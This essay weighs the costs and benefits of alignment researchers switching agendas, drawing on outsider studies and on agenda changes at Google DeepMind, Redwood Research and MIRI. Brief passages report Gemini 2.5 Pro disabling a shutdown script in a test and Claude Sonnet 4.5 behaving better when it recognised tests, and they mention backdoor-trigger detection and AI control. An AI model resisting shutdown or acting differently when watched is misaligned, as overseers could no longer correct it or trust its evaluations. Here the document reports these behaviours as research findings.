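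Winners tended to specialize in another field, and people who listed many scientific interests did slightly worse. A protein crystallographer, for example, explained a puzzling toxicology result with methods that were routine in her own field. Nearly three quarters of the winners built on existing solutions, either their own or other people's. This fits the idea that outsiders bring useful methods, though the losers reused existing solutions about as often.

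InnoCentive's design also removed most of the work of moving to a new problem. The company's scientists wrote a two- or three-page statement that anyone with the right training could follow and that explained how they would judge an answer. A solver could spend a week or two on the problem and then return to their old work. An alignment researcher who changes agenda avoids this work only where someone has done the same preparation, as UK AISI does when it splits a proposal into subproblems.

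### When a leading scientist dies

The idea that specialists share blind spots is hard to test while they still lead their field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. It compared 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked, each a cluster of papers on similar topics, with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

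After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and the increase kept growing for years. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations grew the most, by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from scientists who had been working in other fields, and very little from the star's rivals within the subfield.

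The new papers dealt with the subfield's central topics, but all the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's existing work. Outsiders were answering the specialists' questions by drawing on a different literature, as the argument predicts.

The field gained from the newcomers' arrival, but the reason they had stayed away is less clear. The study found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, so the specialists may have known about the other approaches but faced no pressure to adopt them.

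This is probably compatible with the finding by Hill and colleagues that large pivots are rare among top papers, since a biologist who enters a neighbouring subfield is unlikely to have moved far by their measure. Azoulay and colleagues also compare subfields before and after a death, rather than each entrant's papers before and after the move. A subfield can gain from its entrants even if each of them does somewhat worse than before. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, the older discipline that agent foundations most resembles.

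### More novelty, less value

New teams tend to produce unusual work. In *Fresh Teams Are Associated with Original and Multidisciplinary Research*, Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2021) measured how many of a paper's authors had never worked together. Papers from fresher teams were more original, in the sense that later work tended to cite them without citing the work they built on. They also influenced a wider range of subjects, and both patterns were stronger in larger teams. But the new team may not be the cause, since people who already have an unusual idea may look for new collaborators.

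In *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, Arts and Fleming (2018) used patents to follow inventors into fields that were new to them, measuring novelty by new combinations and value by later citations. Inventors who explored a new field produced more novel but less valuable inventions. A researcher deciding whether to move therefore has to consider what the new agenda lacks. A newcomer's unusual proposals may be useful if the agenda has run out of ideas, but may not be if it has plenty of ideas and too few people who can make them work.

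### Fast and slow fields

Whether breadth beats depth seems to depend on how quickly a field is changing. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, studied theoretical mathematicians before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The collapse made Soviet results available in the West, which sped up research in the areas where Soviet mathematicians had been ahead. Generalists did better in the slower areas, where they could bring in ideas from elsewhere. Specialists gained the advantage in the faster ones, because they understood the new results well enough to use them.

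Generalists know several areas, while outsiders may know only one. Still, the finding suggests that the value of newcomers may depend on the alignment agenda. Experimental work on current AI systems moves very fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The mathematicians' experience suggests that specialists have the advantage in such work. Agent foundations has few new results to absorb, which favours people with broad knowledge. But the comparison is loose, because slow fields in mathematics are often old ones with agreed standards, which agent foundations lacks.

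### Whether the field notices

A newcomer's good result is useful only if others take it up. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans) analysed 90 million papers and found that scholars in large fields struggle to get published, read and cited unless they refer to work that is already famous. Newcomers are the least likely to know which papers are famous. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) found that highly novel papers were more likely to become very highly cited in the long run, but that their recognition came late and often from other fields.

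Most alignment agendas are small, so a newcomer's good post can reach everyone who works on one. Newcomers more often struggle to gain those researchers' trust. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, much of the field lives and works in a few cities and relies on personal connections. Altair, who now has a team in agent foundations, told Transformer that it is far easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, where many researchers post, because existing members have to trust the applicant first.

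Researchers in the older field of natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore their literature and reinvent its methods. An alignment researcher who has learned only from other alignment researchers may bring less to a new field than they think.

### Wentworth's call for physicists

The alignment theorist John Wentworth makes a version of the outsider argument about alignment in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He claims that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. He imagines two newcomers. One spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves. The other works on debate, produces modest but visible results, and keeps his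 funding. If this happens often, the people who remain will be those who chose tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter.

His remedy is to recruit people with about the technical skill of a physicist a few years past their doctorate. In his experience, they can see ways to start on the hard problems when others can't. He explained in a later comment that he had in mind physicists' large stock of applied mathematics, which lets them spot analogies and borrow tools, more than their raw intelligence. He also wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't pick up its habits and return to easy problems.

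Commenters disputed nearly every step of Wentworth's argument. One asked whether physicists given these problems make progress, and whether anything had come of the conference he used as his example. Another pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a determined outsider could spend years on the wrong one. A third doubted that theorists get enough feedback to know when they are going wrong. MATS also corrected Wentworth's account of recruitment, noting that undergraduates had made up only about a fifth of its recent fellows.

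The best evidence that outsiders can solve a field's problems comes from InnoCentive, but it gives Wentworth's argument little support. InnoCentive's problems came with a clear test of success, while the problems he calls hard mostly have no agreed test. The physicists he met had also chosen to attend a conference on alignment theory, so they were probably more interested in these problems, and better at them, than most physicists would be.

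His plan for a separate community might protect unusual ideas, as the death of a star scientist seems to do. But the outsiders in that study published on the specialists' central topics, where specialists could use the results. A community that rarely talks to the rest of the field would have to work harder to get noticed, and might rediscover what others already know.

### Methods that alignment has already borrowed

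*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adapted the idea of debate partly from complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited computing power and only a written proof to check can settle questions in a class called NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is much larger. This gave alignment researchers a precise reason to hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

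The theory that debate borrowed from complexity theory implicitly assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that debates between people ran into the obfuscated arguments that UK AISI's version of debate is meant to withstand. Later versions of the theory limit the honest side to a realistic amount of computing. The borrowed theory helped only after people who understood both complexity theory and alignment had repaired it.

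A more recent warning came from the study of animal behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into their animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that some work on scheming has the same faults. Researchers can apply a warning like this with no new software and little retraining. It is harder to establish whether it has improved the experiments.

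Sparse autoencoders have a similar history, drawing on a 1990s model of how the brain's visual system represents images. They let interpretability researchers break neural networks into parts that are far easier to understand, but they have been less useful in practice than some of their heaviest users hoped.

In the debate case, the researchers who borrowed the method already worked on AI. A field can often get an outside method by reading about it or by paying a specialist for a month's advice. A researcher's move into the field therefore adds only what the field could not have got with less time or money, which is probably the part of a method that people cannot learn from papers.

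### Who gets the benefit, and who chooses to move

A field can benefit from outsiders even if most of them fail. Suppose 50 specialists all attack a problem with the same method, which has a 20% chance of working. They succeed or fail together, so the field's chance of a solution is still 20%. If 50 outsiders each try a different method with only a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

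InnoCentive had the same pattern. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions, 59 (about one in seventeen) won anything. The firms needed only one good answer and paid only for success. A researcher who changes agenda bears the consequences of failure personally, so a move can have a high r for the field and still be a bad bet for the researcher's career.

The results also don't separate the effect of being an outsider from the effect of who chooses to enter. Jeppesen and Lakhani found that women were considerably more likely than men to win, and suggest that exclusion from the scientific establishment gives them a fresh view of problems. But women who read a problem were also less likely to submit a solution, and the researchers accept that many may have entered only when they were confident of winning. The same could be true of people from distant fields. A physicist who reads a chemistry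 problem will usually not attempt it, and the few who do may already have the answer.

The study adjusts statistically for who chose to submit, but it did not measure the expertise of the thousands who read a problem and submitted nothing. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that if those people had tried, success would fall again for problems very far from the solver's field. An alignment researcher whose funder closes their agenda is not moving because of a promising idea, so they should expect a smaller outsider benefit than these winners had.

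### When to expect a benefit, and for how long

Being an outsider is most likely to help when a newcomer can learn the problem quickly, when others can check an answer without trusting its author, and when the specialists have not already drawn on the newcomer's discipline. The entries below are judgements about how far alignment agendas meet these conditions.

| Agenda | Learning the problem | Checking an answer | Who might bring something new |
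|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Quick | Benchmarks, where they are trustworthy | Few machine-learning researchers, since hundreds already work on it |
| Debate experiments | Quick | Measure how often judges are right | Psychologists and other people who study human judgement |
| Debate theory | Quick for a well-stated subproblem | Check the proof | Complexity theorists and game theorists |
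| Agent foundations | Slow | Proofs are checkable, but the value of a definition is disputed | Mathematicians and physicists, with very uncertain results |

Newcomers bring two benefits to a field, which fade at different speeds. The first is that they don't yet share the field's assumptions. This advantage is greatest during ramp-up, when they are least able to use it, and disappears as they learn. The second is knowledge of an outside method, which stays useful longer, until they have tried the method on the problems it suits or colleagues have learned it. If colleagues adopt the method quickly, the field gains more, though the newcomer's advantage ends sooner. AI agents that have read every literature may shorten the time this advantage lasts, although the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues were not very varied despite their wide reading.

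Because the benefit is temporary, it should not raise r over the whole planning horizon. Suppose a newcomer, once established, produces 50% more than a typical specialist for 12 months and then the same amount. The extra output equals 6 months of a specialist's work, so in the rule it has the same effect as subtracting 6 months from L + B. If L + B is 12 months and the new agenda is 1.2 times as valuable as the old one, the shortest horizon that justifies moving falls from 72 months to 36. If the benefit lasts only 4 months, it adds 2 months of output, and the horizon falls only to 60 months.

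## Changes of agenda at Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and MIRI

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the non-profit Redwood Research and MIRI have each changed agenda and then discussed the change in public. For each, this section covers what the team dropped and kept, how soon it had a recognised result in the new agenda, who left, and what the team and its critics think it lost by changing.

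### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

At each step of its calculation, a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to approximate this list by combining a few entries from a much longer dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for one idea that a person could name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They scored an autoencoder on how closely its approximation matched the original list and how few entries it used.

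In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls that the team he leads at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on this technique, and that he learned little in the first half of the year. The scores improved, and the method still worked on very large models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, explains why this was not much help. A perfect match would have been a breakthrough, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew what people could do with a smaller error.

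The team learned more once it tried the autoencoders on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's readable entries would hold up better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model can recall facts about the person or place in a question. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler tools such as probes and steering did better.

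In 2025 the team cut back its work on autoencoders. It still thought them useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast that July, reports that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for interpretability was probably dead. Nanda had earlier seen a low chance that the field would be an "incredibly big deal", and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one.

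A change like that does not justify a move by itself, because a 10% chance of a result worth 100 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a result worth 20. The case for moving depends on how far the chance of the large result has fallen, and the team gives reasons to think it has fallen a long way. The autoencoders' error showed no sign of going away, and models increasingly work through long chains of steps and use outside tools, which makes them harder to reverse-engineer.

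In its December statement, the team gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The researchers now pick problems that matter for making very powerful AI go well, and try the simplest method first. They kept autoencoders as one tool for discovery, along with their experience of working inside networks. They accept that reverse engineering might still succeed with more time, and call it one bet among several. There is no public count of how many people, if any, left over the change.

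One critic saw the new approach as another step away from research that could solve misalignment outright, though a more principled step than some others. If that is right, the change harms the field even if the team's results improve, because fewer people work on the research that would have helped most.

### Whether interpretability skills transfer

Google DeepMind claims that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers "transfer well" to important problems outside reverse engineering. If so, a team loses little in a move like this one, because most of what its researchers know stays useful.

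In the leading example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real conversation. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

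This is good evidence that skill at working inside a network is valuable on a new problem, but it is weak evidence for the tools, because autoencoders did not beat the simple subtraction despite the work put into them.

The team's own example needed no interpretability tools at all. In an artificial test, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they stopped there. Nanda told Wiblin that he had been wrong to think the behaviour might be a real warning sign, and that his manager had always found the project boring.

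In that case, the team carried over the habit of forming a hypothesis and trying to break it, which it admits is hardly unique to interpretability. The claim about tastes is harder to accept, because in the same statement the team describes a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques, and blames that bias for poor decisions. Some of the tacit judgement the team built up in the old agenda was therefore a handicap in the new one.

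Nobody seems to have tested the claim by giving the same safety problems to interpretability researchers and to other, equally experienced machine-learning researchers. The team also made only a small change, applying familiar methods to new problems, so its experience is a reasonable guide for an interpretability researcher who wants to work on monitoring or testing models but a poor one for someone going into debate theory.

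The first results came quickly, but the ramp-up time is hard to measure because the team changed agenda gradually. It had finished the shutdown investigation by July 2025, within about six months of cutting back on autoencoders. But the December statement describes a change that had already been under way for a year, and some of the projects it gives as examples began as ordinary interpretability. The work on known people and places, for instance, was a study with autoencoders.

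### The two-week limit

The Google DeepMind team believes it made serious tactical errors in 2024, before it changed agenda. It thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had measured its work on proxy tasks instead of by the autoencoders' scores.

The team recommends a time limit for exploratory work. Researchers following their curiosity try to get good evidence within two weeks that a direction is working, and drop it if they see no promising signs. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that their findings help with. The team advises setting the period in advance, talking to someone outside the project at the end, and extending it no more than once. Six months contain 13 such periods, so under this limit the team would have had to ask many times what autoencoders were good for.

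The team might not have got the right answer each time. It seems to have run the revealing tests later in the same period, so it could probably have run some of them earlier. But it also says it changed when it did partly because better proxy tasks had become available, since newer models show behaviour, such as recognising tests, that older ones did not. Some of the evidence that persuaded the team therefore did not exist in early 2024.

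A short limit can also end good work. A group led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on a vague question, what the "Assistant" character that a chatbot plays is, before it found a pattern in the network's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that demanding a proxy task from the start might have prevented this discovery. They think Lindsey's group can work with looser rules because it has early access to new models and unusually good research taste. Newcomers to an agenda have neither, which is a reason to give them a limit, but they may also need more than two weeks to recognise a promising sign.

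### Redwood Research

Redwood changed agenda twice in its first two and a half years, and its leaders have been unusually frank about it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt go through the history project by project in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around mid-2025.

Redwood began in mid-2021 with adversarial training, in which people hunt for inputs that make a system fail and the system then trains on them. It aimed to build a filter so reliable that a language model would never continue a piece of fan fiction by describing an injury. The whole staff worked on the project for six months, and then four people finished it. A leading conference accepted the paper, but the filter fell well short of the aim. Redwood at first described the results too favourably and later published a correction. Shlegeris thinks the work had little influence, even on Anthropic's later, quite similar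 filters.

An academic who advised Redwood on a follow-up to the paper thinks that the problem was good but that the team was too slow to give up on its approaches, taking several months to reach a decision it could have made after one or two. Part of the delay came from not knowing the field. The researchers were stuck for a few weeks on a standard difficulty in another form. This is one of the few concrete records of ramp-up time in alignment.

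In late 2021 Redwood decided the first project had gone well, which Shlegeris now thinks was premature, and put part of its staff on interpretability. He had expected the work to suit him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks he chose an agenda to fit the wrong strength, because interpretability mostly needed people to run many simple experiments, while he and Greenblatt were better at thinking about how AI development might go and which safety measures companies could realistically adopt.

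Redwood produced interpretability research that others respected, including a paper that traced how a small language model works out which of two names should come next in a sentence. It also developed a way to score how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Published explanations scored much worse than the team had expected, which helped to end the agenda at Redwood. Meanwhile, Greenblatt had been trying to explain how small models choose between "is" and "was", and found many small rules with exceptions and corrections rather than a tidy mechanism.

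In December 2022, Redwood was running a training programme in interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris grew steadily more doubtful that the agenda made sense. Redwood spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give it an advantage. In one project, on detecting hidden triggers planted in a model, simple methods worked better than the complicated ones Redwood had developed.

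About two years later, Google DeepMind's team adopted much the same rule of trying the simple method first. Redwood never published most of Greenblatt's interpretability work, and outside critics believed much of its other research had also stayed private. Other teams may therefore have spent time learning what Redwood already knew.

Redwood's next agenda was AI control. Its first paper took about four months, with two or three people working on it on average, but about a year passed between Shlegeris's doubts and the paper. Greenblatt had also spent a couple of months working out a general plan before the project began. Shlegeris had been giving talks for years on what an AI company should do if it had to make powerful systems safe immediately, so he had done some of the learning for this third agenda while officially working on the first two.

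The next large paper in the agenda took 16 or 17 months. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think they were lucky to find a setting that was easy to study the first time. They say the second project was slower because of divided attention, less experienced staff and the difficulty of building a realistic test. Four months is therefore a fair estimate of the time to a first result, but it is misleading as an estimate of the time to reach a steady rate of output.

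### Who left Redwood, and what the changes cost

Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months. The figures below are what Shlegeris and Greenblatt remember.

| When | Main work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Adversarial training | 6 or 7 |
| January 2022 | Adversarial training and interpretability | About double the starting number |
| Mid-2022 | Adversarial training and interpretability | About 20, including interns |
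| Late 2023 | AI control | 4 |
| Lowest point, after the first control paper | AI control | 2 researchers |
| About mid-2025 | Mainly AI control | 12 full-time employees |

Some of the people most interested in interpretability left when Redwood lost faith in it, and everyone working on adversarial training left as that project struggled. Shlegeris wanted some of them to go. Interns also left when their terms ended. After the control paper, Redwood seriously considered closing down and sending its remaining staff to AI companies, so it could not promise anyone a secure job. The changes of agenda therefore clearly caused part of the fall from about 20 people to 2, but not all of it.

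Anonymous outside critics wrote in 2023 that Redwood had produced too little for its money. They counted just over $21 million in grants, about $14 million of it for Redwood's own operations and the rest for an office it ran for other groups. They guessed that Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years, and that 25% to 30% of its spending had gone on expanding projects before it had a clear agenda. That share of $14 million is $3.5 million to $4.2 million, but this range is rough because the percentages are guesses and the $14 million is grants received rather than money spent.

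The critics praised Redwood for its willingness to drop failing work. But they thought it could have avoided at least two disruptive changes of direction by consulting more experienced researchers before the projects grew. They pointed to the interpretability programme, which brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a short time when Redwood did not intend to pursue the agenda for more than another six months.

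Redwood's chief executive at the time replied that growing too fast had been the organization's most important error, and that he had gone ahead despite warnings. He denied that the team had been unaware of the state of the field, saying it had read the literature and consulted experts before starting on adversarial training.

The two men who later ran the research saw the main cost elsewhere. Shlegeris thinks it was the time spent on the wrong agenda before leaving it. He said that "what we should have done is not do interpretability", and he believes that if they had thought harder in 2021 about how AI development would go, they would have reached their later conclusions sooner and done different and better work.

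A rough calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose that control was worth twice as much as interpretability, and that Redwood moved a year later than it could have. If a month of interpretability work produced one unit of value, a month of control work would have produced two, so Redwood lost 12 units by delaying. If the move itself used up four months that could have gone to control, Redwood lost eight units by moving, which is less than it lost by delaying. If the move used up the whole year between the doubts and the paper, Redwood lost 24, which is twice as much. The true figure is probably in between, since Redwood finished other work during that year.

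The argument also relies on hindsight. Redwood's doubts about interpretability came largely from doing it, and the same people might not have had them in 2021. Similarly, when Shlegeris regrets not hiring an experienced researcher in Redwood's early days, Greenblatt suspects him of imagining someone with today's knowledge working in 2022. Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now does too little of the ambitious research that would matter most if it worked.

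### MIRI

MIRI made the largest change of the three, because it stopped relying mainly on research. In 2017 it began a new, mostly private line of technical work alongside its work on agent foundations. At the end of 2020 it announced that the new work had largely failed. Shlegeris, who had worked on it at MIRI before Redwood, remembers that MIRI had more or less given up on it by the time Redwood started.

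In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the better hope was to persuade governments to stop the race towards more powerful systems. If, as Soares argues, extra researchers do little to speed up a solution, an organisation loses little by taking its people off research.

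MIRI was in effect forecasting that its old agenda would produce almost nothing within its planning horizon. Given that forecast, nearly any change of agenda is worthwhile, however long the new work takes to learn, so ramp-up time and lost tools hardly affect the decision. The decision depends heavily on the forecast itself, and people who expect powerful AI to arrive later, or who think the theory might still produce results, could accept every other estimate and still reject the change.

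MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024. If its members carry on elsewhere, the field loses only the support that MIRI gave them, though MIRI itself loses their work. MIRI kept its senior figures and its central argument about the danger of advanced AI. It also built a team to study technical questions in AI governance, such as how governments could check that others were keeping to an agreement.

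MIRI's most visible result since the change is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in September 2025. The 20 months between the announcement and the book are a poor measure of ramp-up time because, as at Redwood, the new work had started before the official change. Yudkowsky had been writing for general readers for well over a decade, and in 2023 he had called in *Time* magazine for a halt to the training of the largest AI systems.

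The old and new agendas are also harder to compare here than in the other two cases, because a book contributes by changing what voters and officials do, and nobody has a good estimate of how much this book has changed their behavior.

### What three accounts can establish

None of these cases has a comparison group, because nobody has followed a similar team that had the same doubts but kept its agenda. The closest comparison is Anthropic, which continued its "circuits" work, yet its researchers also carried out the study that Google DeepMind uses as its leading example of the new approach. A team may therefore be able to take on practical problems without giving up its old agenda, although Anthropic had more money and earlier access to models than most teams.

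The people who describe the changes also decided on them, so they have a motive to think that the old agenda was a mistake and the new one is better. When they say they wish they had moved sooner, they are partly praising their present work. Redwood's account is more credible than most because Shlegeris and Greenblatt criticise their own decisions in all three agendas, but they are still choosing which failures to explain, several years later and from memory.

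Like the study of physicists' careers, these cases are subject to survivorship bias. If Redwood had closed after the control paper, as it nearly did, nobody would have recorded the podcast. Teams that stay too long in a failing agenda without noticing also seldom publish their history, which makes staying look less harmful than it is.

The three cases still show that a first result within months is possible, at least for people who were already thinking about the new problem. They also show that a small organisation can lose much of its staff when it changes agenda, which an estimate of one researcher's ramp-up time would not include. The date on which a team announces a change is a bad starting point for measuring how long the change took, because all three organisations had already made part of the move by then.

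## Whether researchers underestimate the cost, and why

The claim that researchers routinely underestimate the cost of changing agendas can mean that their forecasts of ramp-up time are too short, or that they change agendas when they would do better to stay. Underestimating ramp-up time doesn't always lead to a bad change, and the leaders of Redwood and of Google DeepMind's interpretability team think they should have changed agendas sooner.

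The obvious way to test whether researchers underestimate the cost is to compare their forecasts before they change agendas with what happened afterwards. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for alignment researchers, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work and from the few agenda changes on record.

### Forecasts of one's own work

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for people's belief that their current project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this on Canadian university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

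| Task | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis, already near completion | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic task planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other task planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| Academic project, with the deadline written down before the forecast | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |

The averages leave out students who had not finished when the psychologists stopped checking, so they understate the delay. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then. Students were on average 74% sure of their forecasts for the week's academic tasks, twice the share who turned out to be right.

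Even so, students who predicted later finish dates for their theses generally finished later (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). A researcher comparing two agendas may therefore judge correctly which would take longer to learn and still be too optimistic about both.

Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while forecasting, to find out where the optimism came from. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about what might go wrong. When the students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to blame something temporary and outside their control. A researcher who took a year to settle into their last agenda might likewise blame a badly documented codebase. In another experiment, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the forecast, which is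 the idea behind reference-class forecasting. But few researchers have changed agenda often enough to have much experience of their own to draw on.

Researchers seem to make errors similar to the students'. Brauer (2021), in *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies*, analysed 559 weekly tasks reported by two postdoctoral researchers, four graduate students and two undergraduates. Tasks took on average 1.7 times as many hours as expected, and the median was 1.4 times. Coding and writing, which also fill much of an experimental alignment researcher's week, had the worst overruns. The postdocs forecast no better than the undergraduates, though their tasks were different, and nine months of practice improved the group's forecasts only a little. The paper is light-hearted and the group small, but it is one of the few records of researchers' forecasts for their own work.

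PhD projects are closer in length to a change of agenda. *What Took Them So Long* (Van de Schoot, Yerkes and colleagues, 2013) compared the planned and actual lengths of about 300 PhDs at four Dutch universities. According to Erasmus Magazine, candidates took ten months longer than planned on average. The Dutch PhD candidates' network reports in *Four-Year Contract, Five+ Years of Work* (2025) that candidates on four-year contracts still take about five years. But universities and funders set the contract lengths, so these delays show that institutions plan badly and are weak evidence of what the candidates themselves expected.

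*Backward planning*, a study of ways to improve predictions of task completion times, describes underestimation as common across personal, academic and work tasks, but *Self-regulation of time* reports that researchers disagree about whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate. The evidence for underestimation seems strongest for people's predictions of when they will finish substantial tasks of their own, such as ramp-up.

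None of these studies tracked researchers who changed agendas. If such researchers underestimated by the same proportion as the thesis students, a forecast loss of 6 months of output would turn out to be about 10. For a new agenda worth one and a half times the old one, with no tools to rebuild, the shortest horizon that justifies moving would rise from 18 months to about 30. The real error could be larger, because a researcher entering an unfamiliar subject has less information to base a forecast on than a student finishing a thesis, and ramp-up has no deadline unless a grant or fellowship sets one.

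### Mistakes that experience does not correct

An experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, suggests that people may not notice they were too optimistic even after the work is done (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

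The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. METR (2026) started a new experiment with later tools but considers its results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer want to take part if they have to do some of the work without AI.

The programmers' misjudgement is still relevant because they were comparing the time they took with the time they would have taken otherwise. A researcher estimating L makes the same kind of comparison, between what they produced while learning and what they would have produced by staying. If experienced programmers, right after finishing the work, can be wrong about whether they saved or lost time, a researcher's memory of a move two years ago is weak evidence of how much output they lost by moving.

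### Confidence after the first results

People may be most overconfident shortly after they begin something new. In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018), participants did an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing imaginary "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They did not start out overconfident, but after a few cases they had formed theories, many of them wrong, about how to do the task, and their confidence rose sharply. Later cases corrected some of the theories, and confidence levelled off for a time. The other two studies found a similar pattern in financial literacy. Young adults' ratings of their own knowledge rose quickly, while their actual knowledge grew slowly throughout adulthood.

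Nobody has tested this on researchers changing agenda. If it holds for them, it would come at a bad time, because researchers are most likely to decide whether to commit to a new agenda a month or two into a trial project. ARENA participants' ratings of their own skill rose sharply after a single week of interpretability. They may have really learned that much, or the course may have given them just enough theories to feel confident. We can't tell which without a test of skill alongside the ratings.

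A good early result can mislead a whole team too. Redwood's second large paper on AI control took about four times as long as its first, so a schedule based on the first would have been far too short. Such lucky starts are probably common, because newcomers tend to begin with an easy problem, and a team whose first problem turns out to be hard may give up before starting a second. The Redwood example comes from alignment itself, but it is a single case.

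### What a forecast leaves out

Researchers can underestimate the cost of a move even when they forecast carefully. They might list the papers to read, the results to reproduce and the software to write, but they are unlikely to list judgement, because they use it without noticing. Collins's study of the TEA laser shows that scientists can overlook what they know. It is reasonable to infer that this makes researchers' forecasts of a move too short, but nobody has tested it.

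Researchers also know the faults of their old agenda better than those of the new one. After two years on sparse autoencoders, an interpretability researcher can name a dozen things that don't work. They may know about debate mostly from papers, which seldom report failures. Their estimate of r, the relative value of the new agenda, will then be too high even if they correctly estimate the months lost to switching. Redwood took up interpretability before learning how weak the field's published explanations were, which fits the pattern, but one case can't show how common it is. Unfamiliarity can also put people off a new agenda, which makes their estimate of r too low.

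Other people bear some of the cost. Suppose a researcher loses six months of output in moving, and two colleagues in the new team each spend a day a week helping during that time. The colleagues lose 2.4 months, so the total loss is 8.4 months, and a mover who correctly forecast six would have missed over a quarter of it. Van de Schoot and colleagues explain that when a Dutch PhD overruns, the department has to pay for an extension or the candidate has to finish unpaid, while the external funder that set the schedule usually pays nothing. At Redwood, some of the people hired for an agenda left when the leaders dropped it. It is thus well documented that other people bear some of the cost in research, but there seems to be no study of whether people deciding on a move take this into account.

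Finally, researchers who ask others about their moves hear mostly from those who did well. The best measurement of this bias comes from *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016). Levitt surveyed people after a difficult life decision and also surveyed a friend or relative of some of them, so he could use the second survey to see who failed to answer the first. Among people whose friend rated them happier than average after two months, 89.7% of those who had made a change answered, against 83.7% of those who had not. Among less happy people the gap was 1.2 points. He estimates that this difference in response made change look about 10% better than it was after two months and about 20% better after six. Public accounts of a change of agenda are probably more selective than answers to a private survey, because people write them only if they choose to, though nobody has measured by how much.

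### The case that people overestimate the cost

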